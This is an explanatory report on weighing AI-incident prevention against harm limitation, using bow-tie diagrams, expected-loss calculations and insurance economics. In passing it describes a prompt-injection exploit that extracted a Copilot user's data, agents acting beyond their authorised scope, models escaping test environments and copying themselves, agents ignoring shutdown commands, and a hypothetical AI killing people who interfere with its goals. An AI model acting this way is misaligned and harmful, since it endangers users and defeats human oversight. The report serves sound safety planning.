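# Comparing measures that prevent AI incidents with measures that limit their harm

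## What separates reducing a hazard from reducing its consequences

Planners preparing for serious incidents involving artificial intelligence (AI) can spend money on making a dangerous event less likely or on limiting the damage once it has happened. For example, a government with a fixed sum for the coming year could fund stricter testing of AI models before companies release them. It could instead fund a standing team of engineers and officials to contain incidents, which means stopping them from spreading before anyone has removed the cause. Stricter testing does little for the victims of a model that passes the tests and fails later, and the team is idle until something goes wrong.

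Many real measures are harder to classify than the two options in this example. Monitoring, releasing a new model gradually and protecting a hospital's computers can each count as prevention or as response, depending on which event the planner has in mind. Comparing the two kinds of spending therefore requires fixed terms and a rule for sorting measures.

### Incidents, hazards and the other meanings of "hazard"

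*Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024), a paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), bases its definitions on the difference between actual and potential harm. An AI incident is an event, or a series of events, in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system directly or indirectly leads to harm. Four kinds of harm count: injury or damage to people's health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, and harm to property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event or circumstance that could plausibly lead to an AI incident. Near misses are hazards, so if an AI system almost deletes a hospital's records, that is a hazard rather than an incident. The OECD still uses both terms, and its *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media*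 (2026) sorts press reports of incidents and hazards into 14 themes.

Perset and Aranda also grade incidents by severity. A serious AI incident involves, for example, a death or an irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure. An AI disaster is a serious incident that disrupts a community and may test or exceed its capacity to cope with its own resources. Whether an event is a disaster therefore depends partly on the community's capacity to respond. If an AI system that runs ambulance dispatch fails, the result could be a disaster in a town with no fallback, but only a serious incident if dispatchers can switch to radio and paper.

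Disaster researchers use the word "hazard" in another sense, to mean the damaging process itself, such as a flood or an earthquake. They pair it with exposure (the people and property in its path) and vulnerability (how easily those people and property suffer damage). A dam lowers the flood hazard. A ban on building near the river lowers exposure, and raised floors lower vulnerability, though neither changes the flood. Perset and Aranda reason similarly when they note that an explosion at a chemical plant is a greater risk where many people live nearby.

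Security analysts divide risk into threat (who might attack and with what ability), vulnerability (how likely an attack is to succeed) and consequence (how much damage a successful attack does). They usually use "threat" to mean an adversary, while "hazard", if they use it at all, tends to mean a danger without intent behind it, such as a storm. Disaster researchers use "vulnerability" differently, to mean how badly a hazard such as a flood hurts the people it reaches. A disaster researcher and a security analyst can therefore agree that a power company should "reduce vulnerability" when the first means buying spare transformers and the second means buying a better firewall.

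### The bow-tie diagram

Engineers in hazardous industries use a standard diagram to separate prevention from response. They call it a bow-tie because many lines run from the left into a single knot and many run out to the right. According to *Bow Ties in Risk Management*, a handbook from the Center for Chemical Process Safety and the Energy Institute, the earliest known mention is in lecture notes from the British chemical company ICI. Shell was the first large company to build the method fully into its business, and users now include the aviation, rail, mining, nuclear and healthcare industries.

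DASA's *Bow Tie Methodology*, guidance from the Australian regulator of military aviation safety, explains how to draw a bow tie diagram. The analyst begins with the hazard, which has yet another meaning here: a normal, wanted activity, such as flying an aircraft, that is under control but could do harm if control were lost. Next comes the top event, the knot of the bow tie, which is the moment when control is lost. A top event is not yet an accident. In a typical example, an engine fails in flight, but the crew may still land safely.

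The analyst lists causes to the left of the knot, each of which must be able to produce the top event on its own. The consequences go on the right, and DASA recommends wording each as a loss due to an event. The analyst then places controls, also called barriers, on the lines. Preventive barriers stand between a cause and the top event, while mitigating barriers stand between the top event and the harm, which they stop or reduce. CCPS and EI point out that the full accident can occur only if every barrier along one path from cause to harm fails or weakens.

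DASA accepts a measure as a barrier only if it meets three conditions:

- It is effective, meaning that it can detect the problem, decide and act. A fire alarm alone is not a barrier, because it only detects danger. An alarm that sets off a sprinkler is one.
- It is independent of the thing it guards against. A system that draws its power from the engine is no use against engine failure.
- An auditor can check how well it performs.

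The table below applies the method to a hypothetical case involving an AI agent, a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision.

| Part of the bow-tie | Entry for an AI agent that acts outside its authorised scope |
|---|---|
| Hazard, still under control | A coding agent works on a company's software and may use only the systems on a written list |
| Causes | An email or web page carries hidden instructions that the agent follows; the agent misreads an ambiguous request; an attacker takes over the agent |
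| Preventive barriers | A filter that removes suspicious text before the agent reads it; access rights no wider than the task needs; a checkpoint that refuses connections to systems off the list |
| Top event | The agent takes an action on a system that is not on the list |
| Mitigating barriers | An alarm that automatically cancels the agent's passwords; internal walls between parts of the network; backups that the agent cannot reach |
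| Harms | Loss of production data due to deletion; exposure of customer records due to copying; an outage at another firm due to changes the agent made there |

These entries are all plausible. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) describes an agent with remote access to a user's computer that made unrequested changes and left the machine unusable. It also describes an exploit of Microsoft's 365 Copilot in which testers planted instructions in an email and extracted a user's sensitive data without the user's knowledge. Chinese authorities warned of similar risks from OpenClaw, an open-source agent that spread quickly through Chinese companies and local governments in early 2026. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) reports that the country's computer emergency team warned that the agent might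 misunderstand a user and delete emails or core production data. The industry ministry's vulnerability database listed misleading instructions, configuration defects and malicious takeover as routes to unauthorised operations.

Analysts need to take care when listing causes on the left side of a bow-tie. Ezell and colleagues trace agent incidents to system factors such as training data, contextual factors such as a malicious web page, and cognitive errors, in which the agent misreads its situation or chooses badly. They treat these as links in one chain, with the cognitive error closest to the incident. DASA requires each cause to be sufficient by itself, so in a bow-tie the analyst has to merge such a chain into a single cause. Some of their factors, such as poor screening of the agent's inputs and needlessly wide access to tools, are missing or broken barriers under DASA's rules, not causes.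 An analyst who lists them as causes would count the same weakness twice, once as a cause and once as a failed barrier.

Independence matters even more for agents than for engines. A shutdown command that the agent must carry out is not a barrier against an agent that has stopped following instructions. Backups are not independent if the agent has permission to delete them, and neither is a second AI model that checks the first if the same hidden text misleads both.

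Some safety researchers object to barrier diagrams. They argue that showing causes passing through barriers to harm suggests a simple line of events, whereas modern technical systems fail through tangled interactions between their parts. CCPS and EI report this objection and reply that a bow-tie assumes nothing about whether barriers fail through simple or complex processes. The reply is sound as far as it goes, but the diagram shows barriers as separate objects, and the same handbook concedes that a common cause such as underfunding can weaken many of them at once. A budget cut that seems to affect only one barrier may therefore weaken several.

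Engineers describe every top event as a loss of control over a hazard. Writers on AI policy reserve "loss of control" for a much graver situation, in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. An agent that opens the wrong server has caused a top event, but that would grow into a loss of control in the policy writers' sense in only a few imaginable cases.

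### A test for sorting measures

The bow-tie suggests testing whether a measure would still lower the harm if the top event had already happened. If it would, it is a consequence-reducing measure, or "response". A measure that makes the top event less likely is a hazard-reducing measure, or "prevention". A measure that does both belongs on both sides of the bow-tie, and a planner should count both effects.

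Whether a measure counts as prevention or response depends on its effect, not on when someone pays for it. A hospital may buy a backup generator ten years before a blackout, but the generator is still a response measure because it saves lives only after the power fails. Hardening and recovery plans prepared in advance are response measures for the same reason. People often call all such early work "prevention", which causes a good deal of confusion in budget debates.

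**Monitoring.** A developer who finds during testing that a model strays from its instructions, and fixes the fault before release, has prevented a top event among customers. But the top event can also happen during the test. Outlook India's *AI ‘Breaking Loose’* reports a warning from Wang Lihong, a senior official at China's cyberspace regulator, about advanced models that bypass the closed environments meant to contain them and attack real systems outside. If the planner defines the top event as an escape from the test environment, the engineer who monitors the test and shuts the model down is part of the response.

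Monitoring after release is useful only if it leads to action. Zhang and colleagues credit continuous monitoring with helping OpenAI detect and stop automated scams, influence operations and malware campaigns that relied on its models. If the top event is the first malicious use, this counts as response because the campaigns had already started, but stopping a campaign before it reaches anyone counts as prevention if the top event is the first victim's loss. In either case, the barrier consists of the monitor and the staff or software that blocks the account.

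Rapid shutdown of a system that is doing damage reduces harm after the top event, provided that it comes before the harm is complete, so it usually counts as response. Zhang and colleagues give the example of Google, which paused its Gemini model's generation of images of people in February 2024 after a problem with the content. They add that compute providers, which rent out the hardware that AI runs on, could cut off the machines an escaped model would need to spread. Shutdown can also be prevention. If a company withdraws a model because a researcher has shown how to take it over, but nobody has yet done so, no top event has occurred.

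Securing a model's weights, the numbers that training produces, helps prevent theft and also helps the developer limit harm from other incidents. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model, and the developer can suspend it only on its own servers. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) note in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* that anyone with access to the weights can often remove a model's safeguards cheaply, and that Meta's Llama model leaked online a week after the company made it available to researchers on request. If the weights stay on the developer's servers, the developer can still shut the model down when a customer misuses it or an agent leaves its scope. Companies that publish their weights for anyone to download give up this option from the start.

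In a staged release, a developer gives a new model to a few users, then to more. If a top event occurs in an early stage, fewer people and systems are in its path, so the measure lowers harm and counts as response. The developer can also use what it learns in that stage to correct the model before releasing it more widely, which is prevention for the later stages. Bernardi and colleagues mention both uses. They classify staged release as a limit on how AI spreads, and elsewhere recommend it because it gives society time to put protections in place. Splitting its cost between two budget lines would be arbitrary, and assigning the whole cost to one would understate the measure's value on that line.

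Hardening hospitals and power grids covers two kinds of measures. Spare capacity, backup power and drills for restarting a grid reduce the number of people who die in a blackout caused by an AI-assisted attack, but they don't stop the attack from causing it. Finding and repairing flaws in the grid's control software makes the blackout less likely. If the top event is the blackout, backup power is response and the software repair is prevention. If the planner sets the top event earlier, when attackers launch the operation, both are response.

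Hardening a target can even prevent attacks, because an attacker who knows that the target will keep running may not bother to attack it. Military strategists call this deterrence by denial. Punishment can also prevent attacks. A court sentences an attacker long after the harm, but as Bernardi and colleagues observe, the main effect is to deter people who have not yet attacked.

Incident reports can also both limit the harm from one incident and help prevent another. California's Senate Bill 53, a law on large AI developers, requires a report within 24 hours when an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Zhang and colleagues note that this deadline lets the state government respond while it can still help. If another developer whose system has a similar flaw reads the same report months later, it may prevent a repetition.

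### How a different top event changes the sorting

Several of these cases changed sides when the top event moved, and engineering practice does not fix its position. DASA places it at the loss of control and warns against using the final harm. A worked example in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Bow-Tie Diagram* places it later, at structural damage to a ship from a fire or explosion in its magazine. A sprinkler that puts out a magazine fire before the heat weakens the hull would be on the left of that diagram, as prevention. If the top event were instead the outbreak of the fire, the same sprinkler would be on the right, as mitigation, even though its price and the damage it averts would be unchanged.

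Whether a measure counts as prevention depends on which event the speaker has in mind. Zhang and colleagues, writing about AI emergencies, explain their interest in prevention by saying that they care more about fire-resistant building codes, which prevent fires, than about fire escapes, which limit the losses from one. But much of what a fire-resistant code requires, such as walls and doors that hold back flames for an hour, takes effect after a fire has started, so it prevents the loss of the building but not ignition.

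For the coding agent in the table, a planner could choose any of at least three moments as the top event: the agent decides on a forbidden action, the agent carries it out, or somebody suffers a loss. If the top event is the decision, the checkpoint that refuses forbidden connections is response, because it limits the result of a decision the agent has already made. Under the other two choices, the checkpoint is prevention. Automatic cancellation of passwords is response under the first two choices and prevention under the third.

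A statement such as "the ministry spends 70 per cent on prevention" has no definite meaning until the ministry names its top event. Two departments with identical programmes could report opposite priorities if they chose different top events. A department could also appear to rebalance its spending by redrawing the diagram, without changing any project. To compare measures fairly, a planner has to choose one top event, use it for every measure and state it with the result. DASA adds that one hazard may have several top events and that each needs its own diagram. Using a single vague label for all of them makes the diagram confusing.

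One reason to divide prevention from response at an early top event, rather than at the first harm, is that a containment team often does its most useful work after control is lost but before serious harm occurs. If the planner draws the line at harm, as the OECD does in its definition of an incident, nearly every technical safeguard counts as prevention, and only repair and compensation count as response. That division would help little with the choice the government faced at the outset.

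The bow-tie suits sudden events better than slow ones, and some AI risks develop too gradually to have a clear moment when the initial harm occurs. Bernardi and colleagues consider a gradual loss of control to AI decision-makers, in which boards, ministries and armed forces hand over one kind of decision after another because the systems seem more efficient. They treat the initial harm as a state in which AI alone makes high-stakes decisions on a large scale, without effective human oversight. An analyst can choose a threshold, such as the year in which no person reviews a certain class of military decision, but people living through the change might not notice that they had crossed it.

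### Other ways of dividing the measures

Bernardi and colleagues divide measures more finely. They describe a chain of five steps: someone develops an AI capability, the capability spreads to users, somebody uses it in a way that could do harm, an initial harm follows, and that harm leads to a wider impact. Measures aimed at development or spread are "capability-modifying". Measures aimed at the later steps are "adaptation", which has three kinds. Avoidance makes potentially harmful use rarer. Defence reduces the initial harm when such use occurs. Remedy reduces the wider impact of the initial harm.

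The running example is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing fraudulent emails to an arms manufacturer's staff. For avoidance, the company can make staff names and addresses hard to find. For defence, it can train staff to recognise such emails and limit access to sensitive files to a few people. As a remedy, it can keep false documents among the real ones, so that a foreign state that buys the stolen files cannot rely on them.

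Like the three-way scheme, the sorting test takes an earlier step as given, but it divides the causal chain at one point rather than at each step. If the top event is harmful use, avoidance counts as prevention, while defence and remedy count as response. If the top event is the initial harm, defence also counts as prevention, and only remedy counts as response. The three-way scheme is useful for finding measures, because a planner can look for them at each step separately. The single division is easier to use for splitting money between two purposes, provided that the planner has said where it falls. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that a real case has a huge number of causal steps, which an analyst could map onto the scheme in various equally valid ways.

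Bernardi and colleagues also compare their division with one from climate policy, where mitigation means cutting emissions and adaptation means living with the warming that still occurs. They cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27 per cent of climate finance. The comparison can mislead engineers, because mitigation in climate policy addresses the cause, while in a bow-tie diagram it belongs on the right-hand side, with the measures that limit consequences. Their case for more adaptation rests partly on the claim that controls on developers become harder to apply as the number of developers grows.

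The National People's Congress' *Emergency Response Law of the People's Republic of China (Revised in 2024)* (2024) has a chapter on each of four phases of emergency management: prevention and preparedness, monitoring and early warning, response and rescue, and recovery and reconstruction. The law covers natural disasters, accidents, public health emergencies and public security incidents. Zhang and colleagues report that in September 2025 the national standards committee TC260 issued guidelines that apply the same four phases to generative AI services, with ten categories of security incident and four levels of severity. They also propose measures for each phase. The right-hand column below applies the sorting test to some of these measures, with an agent's first action outside its scope as the top event.

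| Phase | Measure proposed by Zhang and colleagues | Side under the sorting test |
|---|---|---|
| Prevention and preparedness | Safeguards that a developer must add when a model reaches a dangerous level of capability | Mostly prevention |
| Prevention and preparedness | Direct lines between developers and authorities for reporting incidents | Response |
| Monitoring and early warning | Regular tests for dangerous capabilities | Prevention |
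| Monitoring and early warning | A watch by compute providers for AI systems that copy themselves | Response |
| Response and rescue | Suspension of access to a dangerous model | Response |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Investigations that look for failures without assigning blame | Prevention and response, for later events |
| Recovery and reconstruction | Exercises that simulate past incidents | Response, for later events |

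The phases follow the order of an emergency, so officials can use them to decide what to work on now, but they do not separate reducing a hazard from reducing its consequences. A phone line between a laboratory and a ministry belongs to the first phase because someone has to install it in advance, yet it is useful mainly after the top event. Monitoring has its own phase although it serves both purposes. An official who counted all first-phase spending as prevention would overstate how much was spent on prevention, perhaps by a lot.

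In Article 5 of the law, the National People's Congress also gives priority to prevention and calls for integrating it with emergency response, but the article contains no method for deciding how much priority is enough. A newer Chinese policy on AI agents, from May 2026, covers both prevention and response in one sentence. Outlook India reports that it requires developers to get better at detecting, intervening in, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by agents. Given the top event in the table, blocking an action before it happens counts as prevention, and recovery counts as response. In September 2026 the Chinese authorities released version 3.0 of their AI Safety Governance Framework, with a revised classification of risks, according to ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings Over Risks* (2026).

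### Who does the planning

Different organizations control different parts of the diagram. AI developers control most of the left side. They choose the training data, run the tests, set the limits on an agent's tools and decide when to release a model. They also control an important part of the right side, since only they can quickly suspend a model that runs on their own servers. Compute providers can watch for AI systems that are spreading across their machines and switch the hardware off. Hospitals, power companies and other infrastructure operators have little influence on how models are built, but they can provide backup power, spare equipment and manual procedures.

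Governments act to reduce both hazards and their consequences, mostly through other organisations. They can require tests and reports from developers, set standards for infrastructure, and run emergency services. Under Chinese national law, a county government must act at once to control a local emergency and report it to the next level of government, which takes over if the county cannot cope. An AI incident may not fit this arrangement well, because the damage may appear in one county's hospitals while the model runs in a data centre in another province or abroad, where the county has no authority to switch anything off.

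The division of roles also affects who gains from each measure. A power company that buys backup equipment protects its customers against AI-assisted attacks, storms and ordinary faults. A developer that tests more strictly pays the cost, while most of the benefit goes to strangers. The government with a fixed budget therefore has to consider what the others would do without its money. A grant for testing that a developer would have carried out anyway prevents no additional incidents. A containment team may also be able to do little about an incident if it has no authority over the servers involved.

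## Expected loss and the value of each kind of measure

To choose between stricter testing and a containment team, the government has to compare their benefits in a common unit. The usual one is expected loss, which is the probability of an incident multiplied by the harm it does, summed over the possible incidents. If an incident has a one-in-ten chance of happening in a year and would cost $10 billion, the expected loss is $1 billion a year. This is a long-run average. Most years would cost nothing, and an occasional one would cost $10 billion.

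Let p be the probability that the top event happens in a given year and c the harm that follows if it does. Prevention lowers p and response lowers c, so the annual savings are:

- prevention: (cut in p) × c
- response: p × (cut in c)

A 10 per cent cut in p lowers p × c by 10 per cent, and so does a 10 per cent cut in c. The two cuts are therefore worth the same, whatever the values of p and c. Because a larger p or c raises the value of both cuts equally, an event's severity is not by itself a reason to concentrate on preventing it, nor is its likelihood by itself a reason to prepare for it instead. The planner needs to know how large a proportional cut the available money can buy in p and in c.

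Prevention and response each save less when the other also works. If prevention cuts p by a fraction a, and response cuts c by a fraction b, the remaining loss is (1 − a) × (1 − b) × p × c, so the joint saving is (a + b − ab) × p × c. The subtracted amount, ab × p × c, is the harm that response would have removed from incidents that no longer happen.

### A worked example

In this illustrative example, an AI incident has a 10 per cent chance of happening each year and would do $10 billion of harm, so the expected loss is $1 billion a year. The government can afford either a prevention programme that cuts the probability by 30 per cent or an equally priced response programme that cuts the harm by 40 per cent. Prevention would reduce the expected loss by $300 million a year and response would reduce it by $400 million, so response is better value.

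If the government funds both programmes, they save $580 million in total, rather than the $700 million reached by adding their separate savings. The response programme saves a further $280 million when prevention is already in place, but prevention saves only a further $180 million when response is already in place. A ministry that justified each programme as if the other did not exist would count $120 million of savings twice.

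Suppose there is also a rare catastrophe, with a probability of 0.2 per cent a year and a loss of $1 trillion. Its expected loss is $2 billion a year, twice that of the ordinary incident, although the catastrophe is fifty times less likely. The same prevention programme makes the catastrophe 30 per cent less likely, but the response programme has no effect on it.

| Programme | Saved on the ordinary incident | Saved on the catastrophe | Total per year |
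|---|---|---|---|
| Prevention only | $300m | $600m | $900m |
| Response only | $400m | $0 | $400m |
| Both | $580m | $600m | $1,180m |

Prevention is now worth more than twice as much as response, though neither programme has changed. The ranking depends on three numbers that a planner would find hard to estimate.

The first is the probability of the catastrophe. Leaving the catastrophe aside, prevention is worth $100 million less than response. Including it adds $300 billion times its annual probability to prevention's relative value. The two are therefore equal at a probability of 1 in 3,000 a year, and response ranks first if the catastrophe is rarer. Planners can't tell whether it is rarer by counting past catastrophes, because they would expect a century without one at 1 in 3,000 and also at 1 in 30,000.

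The ranking also depends on the assumption that response does not reduce the loss from a catastrophe. Under that assumption, response is worth $500 million a year less than prevention. Each percentage point by which it reduced the catastrophic loss would add $20 million a year to its value, so response would be worth more than prevention if it reduced that loss by more than 25 per cent.

Finally, the 30 per cent cut in the catastrophe's probability may be too high, because tests that catch ordinary faults could miss the causes of a catastrophe. But prevention still ranks first as long as it makes the catastrophe more than 5 per cent less likely. Planners call thresholds like this one break-even values, and they can be useful even when nobody knows the true figures. A planner who cannot tell whether the true figure is above or below 1 in 3,000 may prefer to compare regret, which is how much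 worse a choice turns out than the best choice in hindsight.

### Self-protection and self-insurance

Economists have studied the same choice for half a century. Ehrlich and Becker (1972), in *Market Insurance, Self-Insurance, and Self-Protection*, distinguished three ways for a person to deal with a possible loss: buying insurance from a company, spending money to make the loss smaller (self-insurance), and spending money to make it less likely (self-protection). For a homeowner worried about fire, a sprinkler is self-insurance and a safer stove is self-protection. Self-protection corresponds to prevention and self-insurance to response, although *Prevention and Precaution* (Courbage, Peter and colleagues, 2025) uses "prevention" for both.

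A planner who ranks measures by expected loss is neutral about risk, and considers a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion exactly as bad as a certain loss of $1 billion. Most people are risk-averse and would accept a higher expected loss to avoid the worst outcomes. In *Self-insurance, self-protection and increased risk aversion*, Dionne and Eeckhoudt (1985) showed that a more risk-averse person spends more on limiting harm (self-insurance), but not always more on prevention (self-protection).

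*The economics of self-protection* (Peter, 2024), a survey of this research, gives an example that shows why. Someone has wealth of 200 and a 65 per cent chance of losing 100. The person can pay 30 in advance to lower that chance to 35 per cent. The last row of the table adds a self-insurance measure that also costs 30 and has the same average benefit, because it reduces the loss from 100 to about 54.

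| Choice | Wealth if the loss happens | Wealth if it does not | Average wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spend nothing | 100 (65% chance) | 200 (35%) | 135 |
| Spend 30 on self-protection | 70 (35%) | 170 (65%) | 135 |
| Spend 30 on self-insurance | about 116 (65%) | 170 (35%) | 135 |

Self-insurance improves the worse outcome and brings it closer to the better one, so every risk-averse person would choose it. Self-protection makes the worse outcome less likely but also worse, because a person who still suffers the loss has also spent the 30. Ehrlich and Becker had already noticed that paying for self-protection lowers income equally in every outcome and leaves the size of the loss unchanged.

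In Peter's example, self-protection leaves the average and variance of wealth unchanged, but it changes the less likely outcome from an unusually good one to an unusually bad one. A person's choice then depends on how much they dislike gambles of the second kind, a dislike economists call downside risk aversion. Someone for whom each doubling of wealth adds the same satisfaction (logarithmic utility) would value the gamble without self-protection at a certain 127.5 and the gamble with it at only 124.6, so they would turn self-protection down even though they are risk-averse.

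The general model uses a function u for the satisfaction a person gets from wealth. With starting wealth w and spending e on self-protection, the person chooses e to maximise

p(e) × u(w − e − c) + (1 − p(e)) × u(w − e).

At the best level of spending, the satisfaction gained by spending the last dollar equals the satisfaction given up. The gain is the fall in p multiplied by the difference in satisfaction between the two outcomes. The satisfaction given up is what the dollar would otherwise have bought, averaged over the two outcomes. To compare two people, Peter scales their utilities so that the difference between the outcomes is the same for both. Compared with the other person, the more risk-averse person then loses more satisfaction from giving up the dollar in the bad outcome and less in the good one. If the bad outcome is likely, the extra loss there outweighs the smaller loss in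 the good outcome, so the more risk-averse person spends less on self-protection.

A dollar spent on self-insurance saves more than a dollar if the bad outcome occurs, which is when a more risk-averse person values the extra money most. Greater risk aversion therefore always raises spending on self-insurance.

Jullien and colleagues partly resolved the puzzle in 1999. According to Peter, they proved that greater risk aversion raises spending on self-protection if and only if the probability of loss is low enough. The probabilities in the AI example, 10 per cent and 0.2 per cent, are probably low enough that a cautious government would want more prevention as well as more response. This is uncertain because the threshold depends on the preferences of the people compared, and Peter sees no obvious way to test the result on real behaviour. The effect of risk aversion is even harder to predict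 if the measure itself may fail, as a safety test may.

The effect of risk aversion also depends on timing. In *Self-Insurance, Self-Protection, and Saving*, Hofmann and Peter (2016) let people pay in one period for protection in the next, and found that risk aversion then affects spending on prevention and spending on limiting harm in similar ways. When they also let people save, the difference seen in single-period models returned. Saving gives people another way to be better off if a loss occurs, and governments can also save or borrow.

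The guarantee for self-insurance may not hold in the AI example, because the standard model has only one possible loss, which self-insurance reduces. The response programme in the example reduces the ordinary loss but not the catastrophic one, so in a catastrophe the country would suffer the full loss after also having paid for the programme. A very risk-averse government, which cares most about that outcome, might therefore spend less on this kind of response.

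Such a government would also count a dollar of catastrophic loss as worse than a dollar of ordinary loss. If it counted each catastrophic dollar double, prevention would rank first whenever the catastrophe's probability exceeded 1 in 6,000, instead of 1 in 3,000. Response would have to remove 27.5 per cent of the catastrophic loss to match prevention, instead of 25 per cent. This required share would never exceed 30 per cent, the proportion by which prevention cuts the catastrophe's probability, however heavily the government weighted the catastrophe.

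### When a country insures itself

*Self-Insurance, Self-Protection and Market Insurance within the Dual Theory of Choice* (Courbage, 2001) recalls Ehrlich and Becker's finding that the third option, market insurance, is a substitute for self-insurance but can be a complement to self-protection. Market insurance and self-insurance both reduce what a person loses in the bad outcome, so someone who has one needs less of the other. But market insurance can encourage self-protection if the insurer charges safer customers less.

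A whole country usually has no insurer, so *National Adversity* (Ihori and McGuire, 2008) examines a government that has to provide both self-protection and self-insurance. In its example, an island floods every other year without dikes, every six years with six-foot dikes, and every eleven years with fifteen-foot dikes. The island can also stockpile food in dry years for the next flood. For every pound of food it wants in a flood, it must set aside a pound in each dry year if it has no dikes, a fifth of a pound with six-foot dikes, and a tenth of a pound with fifteen-foot dikes.

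Dikes therefore make the stockpile cheaper to maintain. This effect is opposite to the overlap in the expected-loss model, where prevention makes response less valuable, and a planner should count both. For AI incidents, the saving applies to whatever each incident uses up, such as compensation funds and replacement equipment, but not to the salaries of a standing containment team, which are the same whether the team is called out every two years or every eleven.

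Ihori and McGuire also show how separate agencies can go wrong. Suppose one agency buys fairly priced insurance for the entire flood loss and another builds dikes. The country is then equally well off whether or not there is a flood, so the dike agency sees no benefit from preventing one. If it overlooks that dikes lower the cost of insurance, it stops building them. Ihori and McGuire conclude that governments tend to pay too much attention to insurance and too little to reducing risk.

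That conclusion comes from a model, not a survey of government spending. It also depends on nearly complete cover, and no stockpile would compensate a country for the trillion-dollar catastrophe. The more useful lesson for AI planning is that budgets should credit an agency that tests models with the money it saves the agency that responds to the incidents they cause.

### Prevention, response and resilience as layers

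For the most extreme risks, splitting the consequences further can help. *Defence in Depth Against Human Extinction* (Cotton-Barratt, Daniel and Sandberg, 2020) describes three layers of defence. Prevention makes a catastrophe less likely to start. Response, which includes mitigation work done in advance, makes a catastrophe less likely to become global. Resilience makes a global catastrophe less likely to end in extinction, for instance because isolated communities survive and rebuild. If the top event is the start of the catastrophe, response and resilience are both consequence-reducing measures.

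The only harm in this model is extinction, so a better response lowers the probability of extinction rather than the size of the loss. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues calculate that probability by multiplying the probability that a risk causes a catastrophe, the probability that the catastrophe then becomes global, and the probability that a global catastrophe then causes extinction. If these were, for illustration, 1 per cent, 10 per cent and 5 per cent, the probability of extinction would be 1 in 20,000, and halving any one of the three would make it 1 in 40,000.

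Their rule for dividing effort is therefore to find which of the three probabilities the available resources can halve the most times. This extends the proportional comparison from the expected-loss model to three factors. Comparing percentage points would mislead because, in the illustration, taking one point off the 10 per cent lowers the risk of extinction by a tenth, while taking one off the 5 per cent lowers it by a fifth.

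A probability close to 100 per cent is often hard to halve. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues give the example of a large asteroid, which is very likely to cause a global catastrophe once it has struck. There may be little anyone can do to stop that, so they would spend on deflecting asteroids and on securing food production. They also consider a scenario in which an AI system learns unexpectedly fast and kills people to stop them interfering with its goals. They classify the damage as growing in one or a few large steps, or in a very rapid cascade, which would leave few chances to respond. An agent that deliberately tries to reach everyone could also anticipate people's plans for survival, which would weaken resilience. Under the halving rule, these features favour prevention, unless planners can identify one of the few steps in advance and block it.

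They generally advise spending significantly on all three layers, because after the easy improvements to one layer, the next dollar does more good in another. They add that this tends to be right only for a fairly large budget, since a small one may run out before the easy improvements to one layer are finished.

Diminishing returns justify spreading the money between prevention and limiting harm only if successive halvings of the same factor become more expensive. Suppose instead that every halving of p costs $100 million and every halving of c costs $150 million, however many came before. In the AI example, leaving the catastrophe aside, the first halving of p saves $500 million a year, the second $250 million and the third $125 million. Returns in dollars diminish, but the planner should still put the whole budget into prevention, because halving p again is always cheaper than halving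 c.

If each halving costs twice as much as the one before, the first halving of p costs $100 million and the second $200 million, while the first halving of c costs $150 million and the second $300 million. With $450 million, the planner can halve p twice and c once, which leaves an eighth of the expected loss. Spending only on prevention, or only on response, would leave a quarter. With $100 million, the planner can afford only the first halving of p.

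The dikes in the island story follow this pattern. The first six feet cut the frequency of floods by two thirds, and the next nine feet cut it by less than half. Testing AI models may well be similar, if early tests find the common faults and leave only rare ones for later tests to find. A planner would need evidence of this from testing programmes.

### When one layer affects another

The two programmes together save $580 million only if response works equally well on the incidents that prevention would have stopped and on those that get past it. But prevention might mainly stop simple incidents, which are also easy to contain. Suppose response removes 75 per cent of the harm in the incidents that prevention would stop and 25 per cent in the others. It still removes 40 per cent of the harm overall when there is no prevention. Once prevention is in place, only the difficult incidents remain,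 and the two programmes together save $475 million.

The opposite can also happen. If prevention stops the incidents in which response would have removed only 5 per cent of the harm, and response removes 55 per cent of the harm from the others, the joint saving is $685 million. For example, a developer that blocks its agents from doing anything irreversible leaves the response team with incidents it can still repair.

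A shared weakness is more serious, because it can defeat several layers at once. Suppose that each of three layers fails 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. All three then fail together 0.1 per cent of the time. If they all rely on the same monitoring system, and there is also a 1 per cent chance that its failure defeats all three, the probability that they fail together rises to about 1.1 per cent, or eleven times as much. Halving the first layer's independent failures lowers that total only from 1.10 to 1.05 per cent. A planner who relied on the halving rule here would be misled, and the money should go to the monitoring system.

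Multiplying the three probabilities is still correct in this case, because Cotton-Barratt and colleagues define the second and third as conditional on the earlier layers having failed. But it would be a mistake to assume that those two stay the same when the first layer improves. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues acknowledge that they have not modelled interactions between layers, and they give the example of traffic restrictions during a pandemic, which slow the spread of the disease but may also slow research on a treatment.

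Cotton-Barratt and colleagues discuss risk factors, which are events or conditions that weaken several defences, even if they pose no immediate risk of extinction. A global catastrophe can be one, because it may leave people unable to withstand a second, but smaller events can have the same kind of effect. In the deadliest accident in aviation history, two planes collided on a runway. A terrorist attack elsewhere had caused planes to divert to the airport where the collision happened, and the congestion prevented controllers from keeping taxiing aircraft off the route used for take-off. They also warn against storing the plan for a power cut on a computer. An AI containment team would have the same problem if it coordinated through the network under attack.

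### Capacity that serves several hazards

Prevention did better in the example because it acted on two hazards and response acted on one. More generally, a planner should add up what a measure saves on every hazard it affects, including hazards unrelated to AI, such as the storms that backup generators also guard against.

The response programme could be worth much more if it also reduced losses from storms and ordinary cyberattacks. Suppose those losses average $5 billion a year and the programme cuts them by 10 per cent. That saves another $500 million, which raises the value of response to $900 million, the same as prevention. An AI ministry that counted only AI incidents would miss more than half of the programme's value. But only additional benefits count, and if the country already has generators and emergency teams for storms, a second set may save little in a storm.

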